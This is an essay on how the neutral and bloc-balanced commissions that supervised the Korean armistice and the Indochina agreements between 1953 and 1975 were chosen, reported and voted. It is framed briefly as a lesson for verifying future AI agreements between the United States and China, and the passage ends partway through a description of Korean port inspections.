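# Supervisory commissions balanced between rival blocs in Korea and Indochina, and what they show about verifying AI agreements

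## The agreements and the six commissions

Between 1953 and 1973, governments and generals signed four sets of agreements to end wars in Korea and in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, the three countries that had made up French Indochina. In each war a communist side, with Soviet and Chinese backing, fought a side that the United States supported or led. The agreements limited what the former enemies could do with their soldiers and weapons, and six international commissions had the job of checking compliance. The negotiators filled these commissions with states that one side or the other trusted, and they made India the chair of four of them.

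If the United States and China ever agree to limit advanced AI, each will want to know what happens inside the other's facilities, but neither will readily let the other's officials in. They could instead use inspectors from states that each side trusts, an approach these commissions tried for twenty years.

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. The documents of the 1950s mostly call this "supervision" and "control". "Control" is misleading in English because the French *contrôle* means a check, such as a ticket inspection, and French was one of the two official languages of the Vietnam agreement. None of the six commissions could punish a violation. Responsibility for compliance stayed with the commanders in Korea and with the parties in Vietnam.

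### Korea, 1953

The Korean War stopped on 27 July 1953 with an armistice between military commanders, not a peace treaty between governments. The parties were the United Nations Command (UNC), the American-led force that had fought for South Korea, and the northern side, made up of the Korean People's Army and the Chinese People's Volunteers. The full text, *Agreement between the Commander-in-Chief, United Nations Command, on the one hand* (1953), is in "The World and Japan" Database, a Tokyo collection of diplomatic documents. The signatories called the terms purely military. They recommended that a political conference meet within three months to negotiate the withdrawal of foreign forces and a lasting settlement. Until then, the truce had to hold without a political agreement.

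To keep either side from using the armistice to build up its army, paragraph 13(c) barred troop reinforcements. Fresh soldiers could replace departing ones man for man, up to 35,000 a month on each side. Paragraph 13(d) barred new weapons, except as one-for-one replacements of the same type and effectiveness for those lost or worn out. All incoming troops and weapons had to pass through a port of entry, a named harbour, airfield or railway town where inspectors were stationed. There were five in the south, including Pusan and Inchon, and five in the north, including Sinuiju on the Chinese border.

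The two commands had a joint body, the Military Armistice Commission (MAC), with five officers from each side. Its observer teams worked only in the Demilitarised Zone, a four-kilometre-wide strip between the armies, and in the Han River estuary. The ports lay far behind the lines, where neither army wanted enemy officers, so the armistice set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) to inspect them. Its members came from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and it began with twenty inspection teams. Ten were stationed at the ports, and the other ten stayed in reserve near the commission's headquarters, ready to go wherever either side reported a violation.

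Each side had sixty days to hand back the prisoners of war who wanted to go home. Those who had not asked to go went to the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission (NNRC), because neither side would take the other's word for what its prisoners wanted. The NNRC was made up of the same four states and India, which supplied the chairman and all the guards. It could hold the prisoners for 120 days and then had another thirty to help those who chose a neutral country, after which it had to dissolve.

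### Indochina, 1954 and 1962

A year later an international conference at Geneva ended France's war in Indochina. Britain and the Soviet Union were its co-chairs and continued in that role after the conference closed (Lynhiavu, 2003, *No protection and no peace*). According to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*, it produced one agreement for each country, alike in outline but different in detail. Each country had its own International Commission for Supervision and Control (ICSC), made up of India, Canada and Poland.

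Vietnam's agreement was the most demanding. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954) gave the two armies 300 days to separate. French Union forces would gather south of a provisional line across the country, and the People's Army of Vietnam, built up by the communist-led Viet Minh, would gather north of it. Both would move in stages. The French had 80 days to leave Hanoi and 300 to leave the port of Haiphong, while the People's Army gave up its areas in the centre and south on a similar timetable. At every stage a commander gave up ground expecting the other to do the same, which is a good reason to want a third party watching. Civilians could also change zones while the armies moved.

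The agreement contained an arms freeze much like Korea's. It allowed each side to rotate up to 15,500 men a quarter and to replace weapons like for like, all through fourteen points of entry, seven in each zone. It also banned new military bases. As in Korea, the two commands had a Joint Commission with equal numbers from each, and the ICSC was separate from it. The ICSC had more tasks than the NNSC, however. It had to oversee the regrouping of the armies, the demarcation line, the release of prisoners and the inspection of frontiers as well as ports.

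The agreement was flawed from the start because a French general signed for the southern side and, as the Government of Canada notes, nobody signed for the southern Vietnamese. Article 27 bound the signatories' successors as well, but once the French had left, the government in Saigon, which had signed nothing, could dispute that it was a successor.

The Laos agreement was looser on arms. Under the settlement described in the Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, the Lao government could import weapons for its own defence but could not join an alliance, and France could keep two bases and train the army. The Pathet Lao, the communist movement, had to collect its fighters in two northern provinces before joining the army and national politics. That arrangement had broken down into new fighting by 1959. In July 1962 a second Geneva conference, of fourteen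 nations, produced new agreements that declared Laos independent and neutral, and the commission returned to supervise them.

The work in Cambodia was more ordinary. The Government of Canada's *Canada's first steps in peacekeeping* (2026) lists three tasks: separating the combatants, observing the ceasefire and taking part in prisoner exchanges.

### Vietnam, 1973

The Geneva agreement did not prevent a second, much larger war in Vietnam. By 1972 the United States wanted an agreement that would let it leave, and on 27 January 1973 it signed one in Paris with North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the Provisional Revolutionary Government, the political authority of the southern communists. According to the Government of Canada's *Operation GALLANT*, the four signatories formed a Joint Military Commission to carry out the agreement and settle disputes. Two of them were still contesting the same villages,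 so a commission that included both was a poor judge of who had broken the truce.

The agreement therefore created an outside body, the International Commission of Control and Supervision (ICCS), with 1,160 personnel from Canada, Indonesia, Hungary and Poland. It was to help with the exchange of prisoners, watch for restricted war material entering South Vietnam, investigate breaches of the ceasefire and monitor elections in the South. Canada, which had sat on the old commission for nearly two decades, had little faith in the new one and at first joined for only sixty days. It left after six months, and Iran took its place.

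### Blocs, neutrals and balance

A bloc is a group of states that support one another in a wider contest. The two main blocs in these years were the Soviet Union and its communist allies, and the United States and its Western allies. In ordinary usage, a neutral state belongs to neither.

The Korean armistice defined neutral nations differently, as "those nations whose combatant forces have not participated in the hostilities in Korea". Poland and Czechoslovakia met this definition although both were Soviet allies, as did Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral in the ordinary sense. The ordinary meaning is more useful here, because under the armistice's definition an ally that kept its troops at home counts the same as a country with no stake in the war.

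Bloc-balanced membership means that each rival side has the same number of friendly states on a commission, with or without a neutral state between them. Friendly states need not be allies. Switzerland was nobody's ally, but it sat on the UNC's half of the NNSC because the UNC had nominated it. Library and Archives Canada calls the Indochinese version a "troika", with one communist, one Western and one neutral member. The historian Edwin Moise, in a bibliography at Clemson University, divides the 1973 commission into communist Hungary and Poland and anti-communist Canada and Indonesia. Like the NNSC, that commission had no neutral state between the two sides.

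| Commission | Members | Chair | Mandate | Working dates | Reported to | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSC, Korea | Sweden, Switzerland, Poland, Czechoslovakia | None named in the armistice | Inspect incoming troops and arms | Inspections August 1953–June 1956 | MAC, then the commanders | UNC halted inspections in the south; a reduced body remains |
| NNRC, Korea | The same four and India | India | Hold prisoners who had not chosen to go home | 1953–1954 | Commanders of both sides, weekly | Dissolved when its fixed term ran out |
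| ICSC, Vietnam | India, Canada, Poland | India | Supervise regrouping, ceasefire and arms limits | August 1954–1973 | The parties; British and Soviet co-chairmen | Gave way to the ICCS |
| ICSC, Laos | India, Canada, Poland | India | Supervise the 1954 ceasefire, then the 1962 agreement | 1954–1958 and 1962–1974 | The parties; British and Soviet co-chairmen | Adjourned at Lao request, recalled, then wound up |
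| ICSC, Cambodia | India, Canada, Poland | India | Supervise ceasefire and prisoner exchange | August 1954–1969 | The parties; British and Soviet co-chairmen | Withdrew from the country |
| ICCS, Vietnam | Canada (later Iran), Indonesia, Hungary, Poland | Rotated among members | Supervise ceasefire, prisoner exchange and arms limits | January 1973–April 1975 | The Paris signatories | South Vietnam fell |

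The dates make some of these commissions look active for longer than they were. The Cambodian commission, for instance, did much of its work in 1954 and 1955, and Veterans Affairs Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control Indo-China (ICSC)* describes Canada's presence after 1958 as token. The start of the second period in Laos is also less clear than it appears in the table, since Canada dates its own part from May 1961, more than a year before the new agreement.

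### Who reported to whom

In Korea, reports went through three steps. Inspection teams, whether stationed at a port or sent to investigate an alleged violation, reported to the NNSC. The NNSC had to forward a copy of each report to the MAC immediately, in its original language, without waiting to assess it. The NNSC then sent its own evaluation separately, and the MAC could take no final action until it had that evaluation. The MAC then passed the reports to the commanders of the two sides.

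The MAC, or the senior officer of either side acting alone, could ask the NNSC for a special inspection outside the Demilitarised Zone, so a side making an accusation could request one without the other's consent. But the MAC could not reach a verdict without the agreement of the accused side, because it had equal numbers from each command and, under the armistice, no chairman. A finding that the northern side had smuggled in aircraft would go to the MAC, where northern officers held half the seats, and then to the northern commanders themselves. The armistice gave the NNSC no one outside Korea to appeal to.

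The NNRC had a shorter reporting line, sending weekly reports directly to the opposing commanders on how many prisoners had gone home and how many remained.

In Indochina, the reporting chain ended outside the war zone, with the members of the Geneva Conference. In Vietnam, fixed and mobile teams of Indian, Canadian and Polish officers reported to the commission, and if they disagreed, they reported each member's conclusions. The commission then told the parties what they should do to settle an incident or end a violation. If a party refused, or obstructed the commission's work, the commission had to inform the conference members. The most serious questions required unanimity. If the commission could not reach it, it was to send the conference members a majority report and one or more minority reports from the members who disagreed.

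In practice "the members of the Geneva Conference" meant its co-chairmen, Britain and the Soviet Union. They had handled the commissions' business from the beginning. Brendan Kelly writes in the introduction to Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert's *Supervising a peace that never was* that the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, forwarded Canada's invitation to serve. The British government also published the commissions' reports. Moise's list at Clemson University has eleven interim reports from Vietnam between 1954 and 1961, special reports in 1962 and 1965, and four interim reports from Laos. Anyone could read the commission's complaints, which the Korean chain did not provide for. But Britain and the Soviet Union belonged to opposite blocs and had no Indian chairman between them, so a complaint that split the commission was likely to split them too.

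The Joint Commission in Vietnam was also supposed to act on reports, but the Government of Canada judges that it was of little value because the French and the North Vietnamese wanted different things.

A second Paris conference settled the ICCS's reporting rules in February and March 1973, when the first inspectors had already been in Vietnam for a month. Each field team worked beside a local Joint Military Team drawn from the signatories. According to the Government of Canada, the ICCS teams had to report incidents to these joint teams, so reports of truce violations went first to the parties accusing one another of committing them.

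## How the rival sides chose the members

The two sides settled the Korean commission's membership after five months of bargaining, during which they also argued about how much the inspectors could see. The negotiators at Geneva and Paris later worked from that example.

### Korea: from joint teams to neutral nations

The UNC first wanted the two armies to inspect each other. Washington's early instructions to General Matthew Ridgway, the UNC commander, called for observer teams with free and unlimited access to all of Korea, according to Korean War Online's *The Resumption of Negotiations*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the talks. In the autumn of 1951 Ridgway told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, that the northern side might break off the talks over this demand. He thought inspection at selected ports would protect his troops well enough, and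 he feared that northern officers would use unlimited access to gather intelligence.

The UNC's demand was therefore already narrower when its delegates presented it. Ridgway (1951), in *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs*, reported that on 1 December the UNC wanted joint teams at agreed ports and communication centres, free movement along the main routes, and joint photographic flights over the whole country. Nam Il, the chief northern delegate, called this interference in the internal affairs of his side.

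Two days later the northern side proposed instead that neither army bring any troops or weapons into Korea, and that nations neutral in the war check this at ports of entry agreed by both sides. The UNC delegates had not expected such a complete ban or the neutral inspectors. According to Ridgway's telegram of 5 December, the northern general Lee Sang Cho described the new body as a "referee", independent of the MAC, though the MAC could ask it to inspect other places when there was a specific need. Lee would accept members of the United Nations that were not fighting in Korea, such as Poland and Czechoslovakia. When UNC officers asked about Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark, Lee said they would also be acceptable.

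The Americans were divided over the offer. Ridgway wanted to reject it outright and warned the Joint Chiefs that neutral teams would bring political questions into a military truce. Admiral Turner Joy, who led the UNC delegation, was more willing to accept. His staff expected the northern side to evade inspection behind the lines whoever carried it out, so neutral teams might work as well as joint ones. Washington agreed to neutral inspectors on condition that both sides approved the states supplying them and that the teams came under the MAC, and the UNC offered those terms on 12 December. By the end of the month, the UNC was also asking for equal numbers. In a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian (1951), UNC officers explain that they do not mind how many nations take part, as long as each side invites the same number of individuals.

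### The Soviet nomination

Washington had already approached Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, and all three were willing to serve. According to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), the Swiss government agreed in principle on 17 December, four days after an American official raised the matter. Its foreign minister later worried that nomination by one belligerent would discredit Swiss neutrality. The UNC made its formal nominations on 1 February 1952, according to *The Package Proposal*, another chapter of the Army history, on Korean War Online. The northern side did not name Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union until 16 February.

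The UNC accepted Poland and Czechoslovakia at once. The Joint Chiefs had told Ridgway in December that they saw no real difference among the Soviet satellites and would agree to any three. They would not accept the Soviet Union, which they believed was supporting the Chinese and North Korean armies, but they preferred not to say so in the negotiations. Ridgway's instructions were to give no reason if possible and, if pressed, to mention that the Soviet Union was close to Korea and had been involved there before. The northern side did press. Papers Past's *Soviet's Nomination As "Neutral*, a newspaper report of 3 March, reports that a northern spokesman insisted on logical reasons. The request was fair because the Soviet Union had not formally entered the war and so could pass Lee's test as easily as Poland could.

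On 25 February the Americans offered to drop Norway, which had supported the UN action in Korea, if the northern side dropped the Soviet Union. When that failed, they suggested giving up the pretence of neutrality and letting each side choose any states it liked for openly partisan teams, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs told Ridgway that they could tolerate Soviet inspectors but not a document that called the Soviet Union neutral. The northern side showed no interest in the proposal. UNC staff officers had suspected in February that it was preparing to offer concessions on troop rotation and ports if the UNC would accept the Soviet Union.

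By April the talks had stalled so badly that one session lasted fifteen seconds. On 28 April Joy presented a complete draft armistice as a final offer. Its terms are in Ridgway's *The Commander in Chief, United Nations Command (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs*. The UNC would stop asking for limits on military airfields if the northern side accepted both its position on prisoners and a commission of the four states acceptable to both sides. President Truman repeated the offer in a public statement on 7 May (Truman Library, 1952).

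The northern side turned the package down because of the prisoners, but according to Korean War Online's *Summer of Frustration*, the offer removed the airfields and the Soviet seat as issues. The UNC had in effect let the northern side rebuild its airfields in exchange for the Soviet Union's exclusion. The text the commanders signed in July 1953 kept the four states named in April 1952.

### What the definition of "neutral" let through

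The armistice counted a nation as neutral if its forces had not fought in Korea, a definition very close to what Lee had proposed in December 1951. A state could arm or fund one of the armies and still qualify. Norway and Denmark, which belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, would have qualified as easily as Poland and Czechoslovakia. The definition did not exclude the Soviet Union, so the UNC had to rely on its right to refuse a nominee.

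In practice the definition did not determine which states were chosen, because the same paragraph names the four states and records which side nominated each. The other rules in the text, in "The World and Japan" Database, also depend on nomination. Half of every inspection team had to come from each side's nominees, and the commission could act whenever equal numbers of each side's nominees were present. This balancing would have been unnecessary if the states had been neutral in the ordinary sense.

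The word "neutral" still mattered because the usual international body, the United Nations, was unavailable. A 1954 Chinese statement (Marxists Internet Archive, 1954) rejects UN supervision of Korean elections on the ground that the UN was itself a belligerent. The two sides had to choose states themselves, and they could not always agree. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes failed talks in late 1953 about the political conference that the armistice had recommended. The northern side again insisted that the Soviet Union was neutral, South Korea objected to India, and the two sides never agreed on what neutral states would do at the conference.

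### Geneva, 1954

When the Geneva Conference discussed supervision in Indochina, the Korean commission was ten months old and both sides drew on it. In a telegram to Mao Zedong, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, called the planned Indochina body the NNSC, the Korean commission's name. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed India, Pakistan, Poland and Czechoslovakia as members. Zhou (1954) reported in *Telegram, Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong and Others, Regarding the Situation* that the French foreign minister, Georges Bidault, opposed Poland and Czechoslovakia because he believed communist nations could not be neutral.

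A Western delegate argued at greater length against Molotov's list in a speech published by the Office of the Historian. The delegate wanted impartial members and argued that a divided commission would obstruct the peace. Poland and Czechoslovakia were the same states that had used their veto to frustrate the commission in Korea. In its 1954 statement, by contrast, China credited that commission with a positive role. Zhou raised the Korean experience and the veto with Bidault in person and urged both sides to look for common ground (Zhou, 1954, *Telegram, Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong and Others, Regarding Zhou's Conversation*).

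The non-communist delegations had their own lists, none of which included a communist state. On 4 June, the American delegate Walter Bedell Smith told Washington that Cambodia wanted a separate commission of three members, which the conference would choose from India, Pakistan, Burma, the Philippines, Japan, Canada and Italy. The next day, in a conversation published by the Wilson Center (1954), a French diplomat told the Chinese that France considered India neutral, although relations between France and India were not very friendly, and would accept other Asian and African states. Papers Past's *Armistice Talks*, a press report of 7 June, predicted that Bidault would accept the five "Colombo powers" (India, Pakistan, Ceylon, Burma and Indonesia).

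The conference settled on India, Canada and Poland, according to the text of the final declaration in Vancouver Island University's *The Geneva Conference, 1954*. The June exchanges do not show who first proposed the three together, but they help explain the choice. India was on every list. It had no formal seat at the conference, but its envoy, Krishna Menon, was in Geneva talking to the delegations. Poland was one of the two communist states Molotov had asked for, and Canada, which had been on Cambodia's list, gave the West a seat to match Poland's. The Western delegations had asked for impartial members but accepted a commission balanced between the blocs, with one communist member instead of two.

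### Paris, 1973

The 1973 commission returned to the Korean pattern of two members for each side. Canada and Poland stayed on from the old commission, and Indonesia was added on Canada's side and Hungary on Poland's. India lost its place. It had raised its mission in Hanoi to an embassy in January 1972 without doing the same in Saigon, and the South Vietnamese government no longer trusted it as chairman. This distrust is probably the main reason the new commission had no non-aligned chair.

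With no neutral member, the commission needed an even number of members to keep the sides equal. Two would have been enough, but four spread the work of staffing it among more states. In 1973 Indonesia held a seat on the American side even though it belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, the association of states outside the two blocs.

### Balance as the price of agreement

The best argument for letting the rival sides choose the members is that there might otherwise have been no agreements to supervise. In Korea the northern side refused joint teams behind its lines but let neutral ones in. When a UNC general asked in January 1952 why neutral inspectors were not interference too, the Chinese negotiator Hsieh Fang replied that they were a way to keep foreign interference out. Swiss officials quoted by Zala and colleagues considered the NNSC essential to getting an armistice.

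The Korean evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the UNC never tested whether the northern side would accept a commission without its own allies. Lee had called Switzerland, Sweden and Denmark acceptable within two days of the first offer, and a week later the Joint Chiefs were ready to accept any three Soviet satellite states. Settling the membership also didn't end the war, which continued for more than a year because the two sides disagreed about prisoners. Geneva is better evidence because the Western side argued there for a commission without communist members and then gave way.

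The UNC also gave up a good deal of access in the same bargain.

| Issue in Korea | UNC's early position | Northern side's early position | Armistice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors behind the lines | Joint teams from both armies | None | Teams from four nominated states |
| Where they could go | Ports, communication centres and main routes | Nowhere outside the Demilitarised Zone | Ports, and places of reported violations |
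| Ports of entry | Twelve in the north, ten in the south | Three on each side | Five on each side |
| Observation from the air | Over all of Korea | None | None |
| Examination of equipment | No close study of classified equipment | Full examination | No inspection of secret designs |
| Military airfields | No building or repair | No limits | No limits |

Northern resistance explains most of these losses, but it was the UNC that proposed the limit on examining equipment. By March 1952 the UNC was asking for six ports on each side and the northern side was offering five. Ridgway had begun to worry that the northern side would use the neutral teams to collect technical intelligence on American weapons. So on 15 March a UNC officer offered to settle for five ports if the northern side gave up detailed inspection, and his counterpart quickly accepted.

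Ridgway's worry makes sense only because half the inspectors would come from Soviet allies. Balanced membership helped get inspectors into the north, but it also gave the UNC a reason to restrict what they could see in the south.

American leaders could accept the trade because they were not relying much on inspection. According to Korean War Online, they came to depend instead on a planned declaration threatening a wider war if the northern side broke the armistice. As their confidence in that threat grew, they cared less about the airfields. They also doubted that anyone could stop the northern side from rebuilding them.

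## Voting rules and what each could produce

A commission split between two blocs will often disagree about whether a party has broken the agreement, and its voting rule determines what it can do when that happens. Negotiators in Korea, Geneva and Paris tried several rules, from a simple majority to unanimity.

### The rules as written

The Korean armistice, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, requires equal numbers of each side's nominees to be present at NNSC meetings but sets no majority for decisions. It lets the commission adopt whatever rules of procedure it finds necessary. When the two pairs of nominees disagreed, the vote was two against two, and the armistice gave nobody a casting vote and offered no other way to break the tie.

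The armistice gave individual inspectors some room to dissent. Inspection teams could divide into pairs, with one officer from each side's nominees. Each team reported as a whole, but its officers could also submit their own reports, which counted as "informational only". Any member of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission could talk to any member of the Military Armistice Commission (MAC), and the senior officer on either side of the MAC could summon inspectors to explain a report. So a Swedish officer who had seen something a Polish colleague would not sign for had several lawful ways to tell the United Nations Command.

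The NNRC's terms were much clearer. The two sides signed them on 8 June 1953, seven weeks before the armistice itself, and they provided for majority voting in the commission and in its subordinate bodies, which had the same five-nation membership. India was chairman and "umpire", the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war's term for someone who settles the procedure of an enquiry if the parties cannot. Many of the votes would concern a single prisoner. When a prisoner asked to go home, representatives of the five states had to decide immediately, by majority, whether the application was valid. If the two pairs disagreed, India decided. The commission also interpreted its own terms by majority, so India could settle what the rules meant too. The terms made no provision for minority reports, but the members later split over their reports.

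Article 41 of the 1954 agreement on Vietnam, also in "The World and Japan" Database, let the ICSC adopt recommendations by majority and made the Indian chairman's vote decisive if the votes were divided. Three members who all vote yes or no always produce a majority, so the casting vote mattered only when all three wanted different things, or when Canada or Poland abstained and the other disagreed with India.

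Four matters needed unanimity:

- a refusal by one side's forces to make the moves in the regroupment plan
- a violation by one side's forces of the other's zone, territorial waters or air space
- a proposal to amend or add to the agreement
- a decision to reduce the commission's own activities

Illegal arms imports are not on this list, so India could join Canada or Poland in a recommendation against a party that had brought in forbidden weapons, as it did with Canada in the Special Report of 1962. The negotiators kept the veto for the violations they thought most likely to restart the war, where a clear verdict would also have been most useful. Even for those violations, a split commission could send out majority and minority reports.

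Members could also argue about which rule applied. In April 1955 the commission in Laos voted by majority to ask both parties not to strengthen their forces in two contested provinces. The Polish member declared the vote invalid, arguing that the resolution amended the agreement and so needed unanimity.

The second Geneva conference changed the rule for Laos in 1962. Under Articles 14 and 15 of the protocol signed that July, the commission could open and conduct investigations by majority vote, but only at the Lao government's request or with its concurrence. Its conclusions and recommendations had to be unanimous, though members who disagreed could record their differences inside an agreed report. Compared with the Vietnam agreement of 1954, the unanimity requirement extended the veto from a short list of dangerous incidents to almost every finding.

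In 1973 each member had a veto over everything the commission did. The Paris text, in CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (2001), required the ICCS to work by "consultations and unanimity", and its protocol required all four members to agree on every report. If they could not, the commission had to forward their different views to the parties, "but these shall not be considered as reports of the Commission". Three members who agreed therefore could not issue a majority report, whereas in 1954 two members out of three could at least do that.

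### A hypothetical hundred violations

To compare the rules, suppose a commission receives 100 alleged violations, 50 by each side, and the evidence proves 60 of them. Each bloc's members vote to reject every allegation against their own side and uphold every allegation against the other. An impartial member, if there is one, votes according to the evidence.

| Membership and rule | Vote on a proved violation | Findings adopted |
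|---|---|---|
| Two against two, simple majority | 2–2 | 0 |
| One from each bloc and an impartial third, simple majority | 2–1 | 60 |
| Two against two, unanimity | 2–2, with 4–0 required | 0 |

The third member also prevents false findings. On each of the 40 unproved charges, that member votes with the member friendly to the accused side, and the charge fails by two votes to one. A five-member body like the NNRC would reach the same totals by votes of three to two. The exceptions in the Vietnam agreement would slightly reduce the number of findings adopted. If ten of the 60 proved violations were armed intrusions into the other side's zone, the commission would adopt 50 findings and send ten split reports to the conference members.

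Both four-member rules produce zero findings here only because every member votes with their bloc. Suppose instead that each of the two members on the accused side accepts a proved violation one time in ten, independently of the other. A simple majority requires at least one of them to accept it, which happens in 19 per cent of cases, or about eleven findings out of 60. Unanimity requires both, which happens in one per cent of cases, or less than one finding. If the two members always vote the same way, still accepting one violation in ten, each rule produces six findings.

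Under a unanimity rule, any finding has been signed by the accused side's own friends, so it is very hard to dismiss as propaganda. A government that fears being outvoted may also refuse to join a commission without a veto. But these advantages depend on members sometimes being willing to sign findings against their own side, and in the original example they never are.

The 60 findings in the middle row depend just as heavily on the third member's judgement. Suppose 30 of the proved violations are on each side, and the third member always votes with the northern bloc. The commission will adopt all 50 charges against the south, 20 of them unproved, and none of the 30 proved against the north. Anyone who trusted the totals would conclude that only the south had cheated. A three-member commission can be more misleading than a deadlocked one, because it issues its errors as official findings.

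India's voting in Vietnam fits neither version neatly. In a 1975 thesis, *The International Control Commission for Vietnam*, Brosnan found that the Indian delegation sided with the Poles more often than with the Canadians over the commission's life, but with the Canadians on important decisions affecting the South's ability to maintain its security. A tally of votes cannot show whether this was bias, because an impartial chairman would also side with Poland more often if the Polish delegation were right more often. The importance of the decisions also matters at least as much as their number.

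### When Switzerland abstained

An even-numbered commission has a further problem if one of its members takes neutrality seriously. In April 1953, before joining the NNSC, Switzerland told the US State Department that it would serve both parties as an independent and impartial member, not as the agent of the side that had nominated it. Such a member might reasonably abstain when the evidence is unclear or a dispute looks more political than factual.

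This did not work on the NNSC. The Swiss documents edited by Zala and colleagues record that whenever Switzerland abstained, the decision went to the northern side. The northern nominees, Poland and Czechoslovakia, voted together and outvoted Sweden two to one. To restore the balance, the Swiss had to vote with Sweden, which made Switzerland look like one side's advocate, a role it disliked. Zala and colleagues put this down to the rigid tactics of the northern nominees, who always agreed their position beforehand.

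Suppose Switzerland found the evidence unclear on ten charges against each side and abstained on all 20. The commission would uphold all ten charges against the south and reject all ten against the north, so Switzerland would have helped to produce a one-sided record even though it treated both sides the same.

It would not have helped for the Swiss member to leave the room either. The commission could not act without equal numbers of northern and southern nominees, and a walkout would have left two northern and one southern. It would therefore have blocked the decision as surely as a vote against it, and far more visibly.

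The trouble came partly from counting only the votes cast. If a finding had needed three votes out of four, a Swiss abstention would have left the northern nominees one vote short, and no finding would have passed. That rule would have protected Switzerland's neutrality but made deadlock even more common. The 1973 protocol went further and required all four members to agree, so any abstention would have stopped a report.

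In Vietnam, too, India could hardly avoid deciding cases, even if its chairman was impartial about the evidence. If Canada and Poland disagreed and India abstained, there was no majority, and only India had a casting vote. The accused party would then escape a finding.

### Sending, finding and reporting

The votes discussed so far were about findings, but a commission has to make three decisions about an alleged violation: first whether to send a team, then what the team's evidence proves, and finally what to tell outsiders. A member may have a veto over one decision but not another. People who call a commission "deadlocked" often do not specify which decision it failed to make.

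| Commission | Sending a team | Deciding what it found | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSC | Either side's request obliged it to investigate | A two–two split meant no finding | Team reports went to the MAC, with individual ones as information |
| ICSC, Vietnam | On either party's request or its own initiative | Majority, except on listed matters | Majority and minority reports on the violations that needed unanimity |
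| ICSC, Laos, from 1962 | Majority, with the Lao government's request or concurrence | Unanimity | An agreed report that could record differences |
| ICCS | On any party's request or other adequate grounds | Unanimity | Separate views, without the status of a report |

The NNRC is missing because its job was to hold and screen prisoners, not to send teams after alleged violations.

On paper, members had the least power to block sending a team. In Korea, the NNSC had to act on either side's request "without delay", although one side's requests could occupy at most half of the mobile teams at once. Under both Vietnam agreements, a complaint from one party was enough to have a team sent.

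But an inspection also needs inspectors who are willing to go. Half of every NNSC team had to be northern nominees, so Polish and Czechoslovak officers could hold up a team by disputing its instructions or staying in camp. The ICCS was even more vulnerable, because each of its teams had to act as a single body of all four members. If one delegation stayed behind, the other three could still travel to the site, but not as an ICCS team. The protocol required every member to keep representatives at all levels and to replace an absent one immediately, but it set no penalty for failing to do so. This mattered a good deal once the ICCS began work in 1973.

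The host side could also block a visit. In Vietnam in 1954, the ICSC's mobile teams could move freely along the frontiers, the coast and the demarcation line, but they needed the local command's agreement to go anywhere else. In Laos after 1962, the commission needed the government's concurrence for any investigation it started itself. A majority vote among the commission's members could not override a refusal by the host side.

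A veto on sending a team does the most damage because it prevents anyone from gathering evidence at the site. If a mixed team reached a northern airfield and counted twelve undeclared jet fighters, the Polish and Czechoslovak members of the NNSC could vote against a finding and leave the commission without an official view. But the Swedish and Swiss officers would still have seen the aircraft. They could file individual reports, which the NNSC would have to pass to the MAC, and they could answer questions there, so the UNC would still learn about the jets. The dispute over Uiju airfield in the autumn of 1953 showed how much a team's members could still disagree about after reaching a site, but that team had at least made the visit.

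If the team never sets out, it has no findings to put in a minority report. A delay can be almost as bad as a refusal, because a side can fly aircraft out in an afternoon or hide a crate of shells in a warehouse overnight. The lack of an inspection also hurts a host side that has done nothing wrong, because it cannot clear itself and its refusal looks the same as a guilty side's.

The hypothetical 60 proved violations depend on someone having collected the evidence. If each bloc could stop every visit that threatened its own side, all 100 charges would remain accusations, and the impartial third member would have no evidence to judge. Majority voting on findings is therefore worth little unless teams can also investigate over the objections of the accused side's allies.

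A veto on reporting does less harm, as long as the inspectors answer to their own governments. A commission can suppress its official report and so deny the information any official standing, but it can't easily stop a Canadian officer from telling Ottawa. In the first six months in Korea, according to Zala and colleagues, the four members could not produce agreed reports for the MAC on the war material entering and leaving the country.

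A veto on findings may hurt more than a veto on visits when a government already knows, from good aerial photographs or radar tracks, that the other side has cheated. It wants the commission to confirm this in public, so that allies and doubtful neutrals will believe it. Another private report from a friendly officer adds little, and a two–two vote helps the accused side by blocking public confirmation. In the 1950s, though, neither side could see much of what went on inside the other's ports and warehouses, and for most alleged violations a visit was the only way to find out.

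## Inspecting the ports of entry in Korea, 1953–1956

The NNSC sent its first teams to the ports on 12 August 1953, sixteen days after the armistice. The southern teams flew by helicopter from Panmunjom, the village where the commission met, and the northern teams left by train. Friedrich Rihner, the first head of the Swiss delegation, described the journey in a report that Zala and colleagues have published. Because the war had wrecked the railways, some northern teams needed eight days to reach their posts. At Sinanju the train stopped on a plain full of bomb craters, with no station or hut in sight, and the escorts told the inspectors that they had arrived.

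### The teams and their routine

Each of the ten fixed teams at the ports and the ten mobile teams at Panmunjom had four officers, one from each country, plus alternates.

The four countries had equal votes but very unequal delegations. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006) gives starting figures of 75 people for Sweden and 96 for Switzerland, and 300 each for Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Poles and Czechoslovaks ran their own supplies and communications, while the Swedes and Swiss relied on the armistice parties for theirs. Rihner counted three or four people each from Sweden and Switzerland at a typical port, and eight to twelve, sometimes more, each from Poland and Czechoslovakia.

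To see how an inspection worked, suppose the northern side wanted to replace twelve worn-out guns with new ones from China.

1. It declared the shipment to the MAC and the NNSC and explained what had happened to the old guns.
2. Its officers at Manpo, a railway town on the Chinese border, told the team there when the train would arrive.
3. The team, or part of it, went to the station and compared the load with the declaration.
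4. The team reported to the NNSC, which passed a copy to the MAC.
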